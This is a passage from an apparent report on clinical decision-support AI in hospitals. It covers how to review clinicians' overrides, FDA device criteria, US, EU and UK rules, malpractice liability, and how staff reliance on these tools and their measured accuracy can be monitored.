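Clinicians made 40 mistakes by overriding the tool and 40 by following it. A committee that reviews only the overrides will miss the 40 patients whose clinicians followed wrong advice. It will find that 40% of the overrides were mistakes and may press staff to override less.

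Professional guidance can contain a milder version of the same imbalance. In 2024, the US Federation of State Medical Boards advised physicians to be prepared to explain why they followed an AI's recommendation, and to document why they departed from one. It is sensible to expect reasons in both cases, but the Federation asks for a written record only when the physician departs from the recommendation.

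When a decision is hard to reverse, a hospital could ask clinicians for a short reason whether they follow or override the tool. When little is at stake, it could ask for none. It should then review samples of both followed and overridden recommendations. In the example above, a sample of 25 followed recommendations would contain only about one mistake, so the hospital needs a larger sample, or one that focuses on patients who later came to harm or whose treatment changed within a day.

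Senior clinicians and pharmacists from outside the prescriber's line of management are well placed to do the review. They need the power to change the tool's settings as well as to advise staff. For example, if several nurses report that a sepsis alert recommends fluids for dialysis patients, the reviewers should have the protocol changed so that other nurses don't have to challenge the same recommendation.

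### When US law treats the software as a medical device

The hospital's rule works only if clinicians can judge the tool's advice. US law makes this a condition for exempting decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but suppliers use it to decide whether they need FDA clearance or approval before selling a product.

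Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria.

| Criterion | What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Avoid acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns from repeated measurements | A program that detects an irregular rhythm in a heart tracing |
| Medical information | Display, analyse or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | A program that builds a 3D model from a CT scan |
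| Recommendations | Support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | An alarm for sepsis or stroke |
| Independent review | Enable the professional to review the basis for the advice, so as not to rely primarily on it | A ranked list of depression treatments that doesn't give the user the full studies behind it |

Whether measurements count as medical information or a pattern depends partly on how often they are taken. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate clinic visits generally don't form a pattern, but FDA treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as one. Nurses on many wards take vital signs about every four hours, which falls somewhere in between, and FDA accepts that there is a continuum.

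A sepsis alarm is a medical device even if it uses only ordinary medical information, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. This seems to describe the sepsis models that hundreds of US hospitals use. A hospital should ask the supplier whether its model has FDA authorisation and, if not, why the supplier thinks it doesn't need it.

### What independent review requires

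To meet the independent-review criterion, FDA recommends that suppliers give clinicians four kinds of information:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, and the quality those data must have
- a plain-language account of how the supplier developed and tested the algorithm, including the data used and the results
- facts about the individual patient that bear on the advice, including any missing or unexpected data

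Suppliers may use another approach if it also lets a clinician review the basis for the advice. The agency asks them to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on an FDA law blog, read this as a relaxation of the 2022 version. They thought that version's disclosure requirements were almost impossible to meet.

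A large training set doesn't keep a program from counting as a device. One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which its supplier trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It counts as a device because it doesn't show the clinician which information it took from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

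This criterion concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, whether or not they do it, so a supplier could meet it with links that nobody opens. Physicians using CORA had to judge every passage it cited, yet they still abandoned many correct answers. The legal test therefore can't replace a hospital's own test of whether its staff catch errors.

It is also unclear how the criterion applies to an LLM. A supplier can describe the training data in general terms and cite a guideline, but neither explains why the model ranked one diagnosis above another for a particular patient. The guidance mentions AI techniques once, among the approaches a supplier might describe, so the law firm Covington (2026) slightly overstates the case in calling it silent on AI. But the agency doesn't explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criterion.

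### Urgent decisions and automation bias

FDA reasons that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the independent-review criterion, however well the supplier documents it.

The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That article is weak support, but newer evidence, such as the pathology experiment described earlier, backs the concern. The experiment doesn't show, however, whether regulating the software as a device reduces the bias.

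The agency doesn't define "time-critical". In its examples, it would regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, but not a similar program that predicts future events without that deadline, or certain estimates of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that suppliers can't tell which time frames in between are acceptable. For example, the agency might or might not regulate a score that predicts deterioration over the next three days.

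### One recommendation instead of a list

In 2022, FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options. Suppliers complained that they would have to add options even when only one made sense. Under the 2026 guidance, FDA uses enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The device requirements still apply, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce them.

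Gonzalez and Newberger explain that a single specific output still fails the recommendations criterion, but FDA has chosen not to act on the failure. Their account is more precise than Cooley's, which describes such software as potentially exempt. The difference matters to a hospital that signs a five-year contract, because FDA could reverse that choice more easily than Congress could change the law.

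Covington notes that the agency also doesn't explain how to decide that only one option is appropriate. The supplier will often have to make that judgement when it designs the software, before anyone has seen the patient. But the clinician often needs to think about whether a patient has only one reasonable option.

The difficulty appears in one of FDA's own examples, a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The listed inputs don't include allergies or current medicines. A program that used only those inputs could recommend amoxicillin to the 74-year-old patient with a penicillin allergy, or clarithromycin even though she takes warfarin. FDA may have meant the list only as an outline, and the clinician is supposed to consider the recommendation before acting on it.

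### Testing an interaction alert and a chart summary

The four criteria give a fairly clear answer for an ordinary interaction alert and a less certain one for a chart summary.

| Criterion | Interaction alert | Chart summary |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Passes, because it uses coded medicines, diagnoses and allergies | Passes if it uses notes and written reports, but fails if it interprets the X-ray or heart tracing itself |
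| Medical information | Passes | Passes |
| Recommendations | Passes, since FDA names interaction and allergy warnings as examples | Probably passes, since FDA includes patient summaries, though its examples are simple discharge tools |
| Independent review | Passes if it identifies its source and the entries that triggered it | Depends on the links to sources, what it discloses about unread documents, and how urgently clinicians need it |

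An alert that displays only "Major interaction" is less likely to meet FDA's criteria than one that names both medicines, explains the risk of bleeding and links to the current drug label. A hard stop blocks an order, so it arguably directs the prescriber's judgement, which the recommendations criterion doesn't allow. FDA does not discuss hard stops, and their status under this criterion may depend on whether the supplier designed the block or the hospital added it.

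For chart summaries, the guidance's most useful recommendation is to disclose missing data. A line such as "Four scanned documents not read" would have given the clinician in the penicillin example a reason to open them. A clinician can't review the basis for a summary without knowing what the software left out.

The summary's legal status could also change with its use. A supplier that sells it for preparing routine appointments can argue that clinicians have time to check it. That argument is much weaker if the supplier also markets it to emergency departments for deciding immediate treatment. If the summary only repeats facts from the record, it may not count as decision support. Covington reports that FDA has previously treated some documentation software as administrative support, but finds it unclear how the agency now distinguishes the two.

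Exemption from FDA review does not mean that software is accurate. A tool that leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary could still meet all four criteria for exemption, and FDA would not have examined it before the hospital bought it. Exempt software therefore needs more local testing.

### Transparency rules that the US has withdrawn

Until recently, hospitals could also rely on rules from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies EHR software. Its HTI-1 rule required suppliers of certified software to make "source attributes" available by the end of 2024. These attributes, often called a model card, describe a tool somewhat like the label on a medicine.

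HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what the source attributes cover, including who developed and paid for the tool, its intended uses, the uses it is not meant for, and the data used to train and test it. The software had to give users access to a plain-language description. At the time, ONC urged clinicians in its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) to tell their leaders and EHR suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

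A year later, ONC proposed abolishing the model cards as part of HTI-5, a rule that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC's reasons were that the cards lacked demonstrated clinical utility and that White House policy was to deregulate AI. But the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

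ONC published the final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. The final version removes only 14 criteria, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) confirms that the source attributes are among the requirements it ends. The rule also ends HTI-1's requirement that suppliers of predictive tools carry out risk management. It deletes a specific reference to checking for drug interactions and allergies, but certified software must still support decision tools that use medicines and allergies as data.

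ONC relied partly on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information in model cards. Developers had an interest in reporting this, because preparing the cards cost them money. The reports are still believable, since few clinicians will read about training data between patients. But low use at the bedside doesn't make the cards worthless, because a hospital committee can read a card once on behalf of thousands of clinicians.

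Suppliers can still provide the information when it is no longer required. *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), a law firm alert in Legal 500, predicts that many of the removed capabilities will now depend on contracts and market expectations. It adds that hospitals should not expect lower prices, since ONC assumes that suppliers will invest their savings. Small clinics will probably find it hardest to secure these capabilities by contract, because they have little bargaining power over a large EHR supplier.

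Hospitals that can still see the source attributes of their current tools should save a copy. New contracts should require the same information, test results for different groups of patients, notice before the supplier changes the model, and access to logs of the advice clinicians saw. FDA's exemption gives hospitals some leverage, because a supplier that claims its software lets clinicians review the basis for its advice should be able to explain that basis to a customer.

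### Human oversight in the EU and the UK

FDA considers automation bias when it decides whether software needs regulation, while the EU's AI Act names the bias in its requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in a particular case. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

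The word "authority" matters in a case like Hart's because a nurse who understands an alert perfectly but has to obey a colleague who cites it doesn't have effective oversight. However, the Act doesn't set a pass mark, such as the share of wrong recommendations staff should resist. A hospital could comply by training staff and writing a policy, and still not know whether staff catch errors.

Under the EU AI Act, AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU device law. This includes much of the AI that informs diagnosis or treatment. Device law has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. A drug-interaction alert that applies only rules written by people may not be AI under the Act, but it can still be a medical device.

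These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. They were due to begin on 2 August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them by a year. European hospitals therefore have time to measure how their staff respond to wrong advice before the duties begin.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, oversees software that meets the definition of a medical device. In England, NHS safety standards also require manufacturers of health software and the organisations that install it to identify and reduce its hazards, with a qualified clinician responsible for the process. The safety assessment therefore includes the hospital's own choices, such as hiding an alert or shortening appointments.

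### Following wrong advice and overriding right advice

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. Whether the clinician agreed with the software does not by itself decide the claim.

| | Followed wrong advice | Overrode right advice |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Recommends amoxicillin and gives no allergy warning | Warns that clarithromycin can cause bleeding with warfarin |
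| The clinician | Prescribes amoxicillin without asking about allergies | Dismisses the warning and prescribes clarithromycin |
| The harm | A severe allergic reaction | A severe bleed |
| Main question about care | Would a competent clinician have asked about allergies? | Would a competent clinician have chosen another antibiotic or arranged extra blood tests? |
| Main question about cause | Would the patient have mentioned the reaction? | Would either step have prevented the bleed? |

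In the first case, the tool's recommendation is a poor defence, because asking about allergies before prescribing penicillin is basic practice and takes seconds. The outcome might be different if the clinician had asked and the patient had forgotten the reaction, because the clinician would have met the standard of care despite following wrong advice.

The override in the second case is not negligent in itself either. The patient might have had good reasons to avoid the other suitable antibiotics, and the clinician might have ordered a clotting test for two days later and told her which signs of bleeding to watch for. She could bleed despite reasonable care. But if the log shows that the clinician closed the warning after one second and arranged no tests, the patient's lawyer has strong evidence that the clinician ignored a known danger.

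Overriding correct advice is harder to defend than following wrong advice, even when the quality of care is the same, because the record contains a dated warning that proved right. A clinician who followed wrong advice can argue that the software missed the danger too. An override note should therefore state the fact that justified the decision and the plan for managing the risk, because "clinical judgement" alone doesn't explain the decision.

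Responsibility may also extend beyond the clinician. In the amoxicillin case, the supplier may not have disclosed that its software ignores scanned letters, or the hospital may have known this but never told its staff. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and a patient may also claim that the hospital chose or maintained the software carelessly. A claim against the supplier may depend on product liability law, which the EU has revised to treat software as a product. Member states must apply the revised rules to products sold from 9 December 2026. The contract between the hospital and the supplier may settle which of them pays, so the hospital should check whether it has agreed to cover the supplier's losses.

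### How mock jurors judge the two errors

Experiments with members of the public suggest that people treat the two errors differently. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who was sued by a patient after missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but some participants read that an AI had also missed the abnormality, while others read that the AI had found it.

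In the brain bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality the radiologist missed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too and about 56% when no AI was used. The cancer case was similar, with about 79% siding with the patient when the AI had been right and 64% when it had been wrong. Participants were therefore considerably more likely to side against a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI, but only slightly less likely to side against one who made the same mistake as the AI than one who used no AI.

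Part of this difference may be fair. A radiologist who received a correct warning had an extra chance to find the bleed, and ignoring the warning may show less care than missing the bleed without one. But participants knew how the case had ended. The radiologist might have dismissed dozens of false alarms that week, and someone who sees only the one correct alert can easily overestimate how obvious it was. A hospital defending an override should be able to show how often similar alerts had been false.

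In a 2021 study, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults a story in which an AI recommended either a standard or an unusual dose of a drug, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants showed no similar preference for physicians who rejected it and gave the standard dose.

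This finding should worry a hospital that wants clinicians to resist strange advice. Giving the usual treatment is normally the safest legal course, but these participants did not clearly judge a physician more favorably for choosing it over the AI's suggestion. But both experiments used short written stories, and participants decided alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, and many claims settle before trial. The percentages are therefore more useful as evidence of a bias than as forecasts of jury verdicts.

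### What courts have decided and what scholars predict

US courts have ruled on very few injuries involving clinical AI, so Michelle Mello and Neel Guha's 2024 review of the case law drew largely on disputes about older kinds of software. Ordinary negligence rules apply to clinicians who use AI, but no settled rule requires them to use it, follow it, or treat its output as the standard of care.

Older cases show how such a duty could develop. In 1932, in *The T.J. Hooper*, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings, although such radios were not yet standard. In 1974, in *Helling v. Carey*, Washington State's highest court found two eye specialists negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although their profession did not routinely offer it at her age.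 Courts have seldom followed *Helling* in other medical cases, and they usually give great weight to what competent clinicians normally do.

English law also starts from professional practice. Under the 1957 *Bolam* decision, doctors are generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. The 1997 *Bolitho* decision added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. A doctor who follows an AI because colleagues do the same might satisfy *Bolam* but not *Bolitho* if nobody had good evidence that the tool worked.

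Scholars disagree about how, or at least how soon, malpractice law will change. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that the law then encouraged physicians to use AI mainly to confirm decisions they would have made anyway, because following usual practice protected them, but they expected the standard of care to change over time. The same year, Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted that malpractice law would eventually require machine diagnosis once it was clearly better than a doctor's.

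That last condition is hard to meet. A tool that beats physicians on written cases may not improve patients' health, and the Penda outcome trial could not establish that its tool did. Even strong evidence for one use, such as reading a particular kind of scan, would not justify a duty to follow the same company's chart summaries. A duty to consult a tool would also differ from a duty to obey it. A court could expect a doctor to look at an interaction alert and still accept a sound reason for overriding it.

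The wording of a hospital's policy can affect how a decision to overrule an alert is judged. In many US courts, a patient's lawyer can offer the policy as evidence of what reasonable care required, although it doesn't usually settle the question. If the policy says staff "must follow" sepsis alerts, a nurse who refuses to give harmful fluids may have to explain why they broke it. The same nurse would have complied with a policy that staff "must assess the patient promptly after an alert and act on their findings."

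## Monitoring whether advice has become routine authority

A hospital with a careful policy on overrides can still find, two years later, that its staff cannot work without the tool. Ordinary management decisions are enough to cause this. For example, the hospital may turn on a new feature from its EHR supplier, a clinic may book more patients because visits are quicker, and a committee may write the tool's score into a quality target. Each decision may be sensible, but together they make the tool hard to turn off. The hospital therefore needs to monitor how its staff use the tool and how its rules incorporate it, as well as how accurate it is.

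### How widely hospitals use these tools

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey responses from 2,203 US hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. After weighting the responses to represent hospitals nationally, they estimated that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI.

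| Use of AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded visits | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks, such as sepsis | 70% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Drafting discharge summaries | 34% |
| Summarising charts for nursing handovers | 33% |
| Summarising charts when patients move between care settings | 26% |

Hospital use of generative AI integrated with the EHR roughly doubled in a year. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024, and expected about half to use it by the end of 2025. The fairest comparison is with the 61% of hospitals that had integrated tools in 2025, because the 77% that had any tools includes hospitals whose tools were not integrated.

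The survey shows how many hospitals have these tools, but not how much they rely on them. One person answers for each hospital, and a hospital that uses chart summaries on a single ward counts the same as one that uses them everywhere.

Suppliers' figures suggest heavy use. Epic announced in early 2026 that its chart summaries were used more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. By August, Epic claimed that more than 300 health care organisations used them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Nobody outside the company has audited these numbers, and Epic didn't define a "use" in its announcement, so the count may include clinicians who only glance at a summary on the way to the lab results as well as those who read it closely.

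### Switching on a feature that comes with the record

Many hospitals get these tools from their EHR supplier. Among hospitals that use AI to draft discharge summaries, 67% rely only on that supplier's product. Richwine and colleagues also found that hospitals using their supplier's AI had about 2.5 more uses for AI than hospitals that didn't, after adjusting for size, ownership and other characteristics. Easy access may explain the difference, but hospitals that are keen on AI may also be quicker to try whatever their supplier offers.

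A bundled tool can read the record without anyone copying text into another program, and it gives small hospitals a feature they could rarely build themselves. But when a hospital buys a separate product, someone usually has to compare it with its rivals, test it and negotiate a contract. The hospital can easily skip those steps when the feature arrives in an update. No survey seems to have measured how often hospitals skip them.

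Other suppliers are also making it easier to introduce a tool across a health system all at once. Abridge (2026), which sells an AI scribe, says health systems can give its decision support to every clinician through "a single organizational decision".

A hospital can start small with a bundled feature and still expand it on little evidence. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, tried Epic's drafts of comments on test results in one clinic in December 2025, then quickly extended them across the system. Clinicians who started from a draft saved an average of nine seconds per comment. If each of the 55,000 messages written with the tool's help saved that much time, the total would be about 138 hours across the system. That saving may be useful, but it doesn't justify shortening appointments.

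In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published a framework with seven elements. It covers governance, validation, equity and incident reporting, according to *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a paper from Idem Labs, which sells AI audits. Accreditation doesn't currently depend on following the framework. A hospital can apply it to bundled features by requiring the same approval to switch one on as to buy a product.

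The newest connection between an LLM and patient records raises the same issue. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (1 September 2026) confirms that hospitals can link ChatGPT to Epic records. Clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, either in ChatGPT or, at some hospitals, inside the EHR. Heymann infers that the link uses the standard route open to any outside developer, without a special agreement with Epic.

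According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, ChatGPT can currently read the record but can't change a note or place an order, and clinicians remain responsible for checking the chart. Read-only access stops the software from directly writing an error into the record, but a clinician can still act on a wrong answer. OpenAI reports that physicians rated responses as safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings, or all but about 39. Heymann points out that OpenAI has published no method for this evaluation and that nobody has replicated it.

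### What Stanford monitors in ChatEHR

Stanford built ChatEHR itself, so it can decide who uses the tool, which model runs it and what to measure. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers et al., 2026) describes the first three months after Stanford offered it to about 7,000 physicians and other clinicians in September 2025. Users are first told, in a video, to verify the output. By the time of the report, 1,075 people had watched the video and had opened more than 23,000 sessions.

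Stanford monitors whether the system runs properly, whether its output is accurate and whether it does any good. For fixed tasks, such as screening patients for hospice care, it tests the model on a set of records with clinician-checked answers, and repeats the test when a supplier updates or retires a model. With a bundled tool, a hospital may not know that the model has changed, but it can still do some local testing. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic supports open-source software for this.

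For summaries, the Stanford team sampled 10% of conversations and compared each claim with the record. The 719 summaries in the sample averaged 0.73 fabrications and 1.60 statements that contradicted the record. Half had at most one such error. Few hospitals publish such figures about their own tools. The method checks only what a summary includes, so it can't count missing facts. User ratings are unlikely to reveal these omissions, because only about 5% of users give any.

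Stanford's evidence of benefit is weaker than its evidence of accuracy. Shah and colleagues assume that each query saves 10 minutes. With 100 daily users making three queries each, that is 50 hours a day, or about $2.2 million a year. Stanford's logs showed savings of at most three minutes per discharge summary. Chart queries are a different task, but if each saved three minutes, the estimate would fall to about $660,000.

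One of Stanford's fixed tasks shows how a hospital can come to depend on a tool. It screens inpatients for transfer to a unit for less severe cases, saving case managers from reading about 120 charts a day, which would take roughly four hours. Stanford credits the 1,700 transfers a year with more than $2 million in revenue. Yet Shah and colleagues give no performance figure for this tool, because it went live before the hospital consistently collected staff feedback on such tasks. The screening may work very well, but Stanford also has a strong incentive to leave it on, because without it the hospital would need to find four hours of staff time a day or accept slower transfers.

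### Signs that advice is hardening into routine

A hospital can look for signs of growing reliance in its logs and its policies. Each sign has at least one innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Edits before signing | Staff sign more drafts unchanged than they used to | Whether the drafts improved or staff stopped reading them |
| Time to signature | Staff sign sooner than anyone could have read the text | Whether those who took longer were checking or had been interrupted |
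| Opening of sources | Staff seldom open the linked notes, even for high-risk statements | Whether they understood what they opened, or already knew the patient |
| Overrides by outcome | Staff follow a growing share of the wrong advice | Why they followed it |
| Performance during outages | Work slows or errors rise when the tool is down | Whether staff have lost skill or only lack time |
| Rules that refer to the score | Protocols, targets or staffing plans depend on the tool | Whether staff obey the rules at the bedside |

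Time to signature is most informative when it is very short. A 400-word discharge summary takes more than a minute and a half to read at an ordinary pace, so a physician who signs it 15 seconds after first opening it cannot have read it all. A signature after five minutes is much weaker evidence that the physician did read it.

A hospital can test whether a ward has come to depend on chart summaries by warning the staff, switching off only the summaries for one shift, and comparing that shift with others on the same weekday. If the ward falls an hour behind, its schedule depends on the summaries, even if they are officially optional. Outages of the whole EHR are less informative because the hospital can't separate the effect of losing the tool from the effect of losing everything else.

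Searching for rules that mention the tool takes the least work. Once a year, someone can look for its name in protocols, order sets, dashboards, bonus schemes and staffing plans, and record when each reference appeared. Comparing these dates with the logs can help show whether staff began routinely following the tool's advice before or after it was written into policy.

There seem to be no published thresholds for any of these signs, so a hospital should compare its current figures with those from the tool's first months. Research on tools already in use is scarce. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found that only two of its 20 studies evaluated a tool after deployment.

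### Why fewer overrides can be good or bad news

Suppose two hospitals start with the figures from the earlier example, with clinicians overriding 100 of 1,000 recommendations each month. A year later, overrides in both have fallen to 72 a month, in one hospital because the tool has improved and in the other because the clinicians have become less watchful.

| | At the start | Better tool | Weaker scrutiny |
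|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 60 | 30 | 43 |
| Right ones overridden | 40 | 42 | 29 |
| Total overrides | 100 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed | 40 | 20 | 57 |

Both hospitals would report the same fall in overrides. In the first, clinicians follow half as much wrong advice as before, because the tool gives less and they still catch 60% of it. In the second, clinicians follow about 40% more wrong advice than before.

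Reviewing a random sample of cases, as a pharmacist could for interaction alerts, would distinguish the two. The useful measure is the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians override, which stays at 60% in the first hospital and falls to 43% in the second. When a tool is very accurate, the sample may contain too few errors to estimate this share, and the hospital will learn more by repeating its test with advice known to be wrong.

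### How successful treatment makes a tool look worse

When staff act on a tool's predictions, they change what happens to patients, and so change the data that hospitals use to judge the tool. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without an alert. The tool flags 80 of them, along with 120 patients who would have been fine. Staff treat all 200 flagged patients, which prevents 40 of the 80 expected deteriorations.

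| | Before staff act on alerts | After staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Sensitivity | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |

The software flags the same patients in both columns. It seems less accurate in the second only because 40 patients who would have deteriorated did not, so they count as false alarms. If treatment prevented every deterioration among the flagged patients, measured sensitivity would be zero.

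A committee that saw only the accuracy figures might withdraw the tool, and 40 more patients in every 1,000 would then deteriorate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) warn of this mistake in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that if a model is well calibrated (its predicted risks match what happens) both before and after clinicians start using it to choose treatments, then using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. In the example, the flagged group had a 40% risk. If 40% of them still deteriorate once staff respond to the alerts, the response isn't helping.

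But accuracy may also fall for reasons other than success, such as a change in how the hospital records vital signs or in the patients it treats. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes how researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tracked a live model of readmission risk each month by dividing actual readmissions by predicted readmissions. In the deterioration example, this ratio would fall from 1 to 0.5 among flagged patients, but it would fall in the same way if the model had begun to overestimate everyone's risk. Vanderbilt's ratio could also fall if more patients were readmitted to other hospitals, because its records wouldn't capture them.

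Supporters of a disappointing tool can misuse this argument. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it offers a new way to interpret results such as Michigan's, where Epic's first sepsis model caught 843 patients with sepsis and missed 1,709. Prevention can't explain most of that failure. For the model's true sensitivity to have been 80%, its alerts would have had to prevent about 6,000 more cases. It flagged only 6,971 stays, so nearly every alert would have had to be correct.

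### When a poor prognosis confirms itself

The opposite error is more dangerous, because a harmful tool can look accurate. This can happen when clinicians give less treatment to patients with a poor prognosis, perhaps because the treatment is scarce or they expect it to be futile.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and the hospital treats only patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would benefit and keeps treating those who would not.

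The figures below are invented to show the effect on 1,000 patients, half with each kind of tumour.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Area under the curve | 60% | 71% |

The new policy withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, and 100 of them lose their chance of living six months. The model had predicted that these patients would die sooner, so withholding treatment makes its predictions come true more often and raises its measured accuracy. Someone who monitored only accuracy would conclude that the policy had worked.

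The radiotherapy case is hypothetical and doesn't show how often such harm occurs. In simulations, however, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that such harm could arise with ordinary treatment effects, and that the area under the curve could rise by more than 10 percentage points.

They also give rules for interpreting a change in accuracy. If a hospital now treats only high-risk patients, a fall in the area under the curve suggests benefit if it previously treated nobody, but harm if it previously treated everybody. The rules assume that every patient previously received the same care and that the model adds one yes-or-no fact. On a real ward, doctors were already treating some patients and not others, so the rules are more useful as a warning against relying on accuracy alone than as a way to decide whether a tool works.

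### What happens when a model learns from its own effects

Suppliers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent records. In the deterioration example, patients like the 200 flagged ones have a 20% risk in those records because they received extra treatment. If the hospital sends alerts only above a 30% risk, the retrained model could stop flagging such patients. Staff would then stop giving them the extra treatment, and 40 more out of every 200 would deteriorate.

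Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated how predictive models can become unreliable in use, drawing on 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. Their models predicted kidney injury and death, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023). Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes three scenarios. In the first, retraining initially helped a model but could later make it worse. In the second, one model's success distorted the data for a later one. For example, a sepsis alert that prevents sepsis also prevents some deaths, so a new model for predicting death would learn from altered records. In the third, two models ran together, and acting on one made the other's predictions out of date.

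A simulation can show that these effects are possible, but their size in a real hospital depends on how often staff act on the predictions and how well the treatment works. Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients the predictions affected. That record is essential, but leaving those patients out of the training data would cause a new problem by removing the patients at highest risk. Hospitals also need recent data on similar patients whose clinicians did not see the predictions.

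### Using the tool's output to judge clinicians

A tool gains even more authority when a hospital uses it to evaluate staff, as Penda did when it ranked clinicians by their unresolved red alerts.

Suppose a hospital sets a target of giving antibiotics within an hour of a sepsis alert, and 20 of 100 alerts are right. A doctor who gives all 100 patients antibiotics within the hour scores 100%, while one who examines them all and treats only the 20 with sepsis scores 20%, despite giving much better care. A fair measure would count how many patients judged by independent reviewers to have sepsis received antibiotics in time, including patients the tool missed. It would also count how many patients received antibiotics they did not need.

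Deference can also distort how a hospital measures the tool's performance. For some fixed tasks, Stanford counts a clinician's agreement with the tool as good performance and adds these judgements to the records it uses for future tests. This is a practical way to collect expert opinion, but it works only if the clinicians judge independently. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 patients, 200 of them wrongly, and clinicians accept all the correct flags and half of the wrong ones. The tool's measured accuracy will be 90% instead of 80%, and the test set will contain 100 wrong answers. A better model that correctly leaves those 100 patients unflagged will be marked wrong on each of them.

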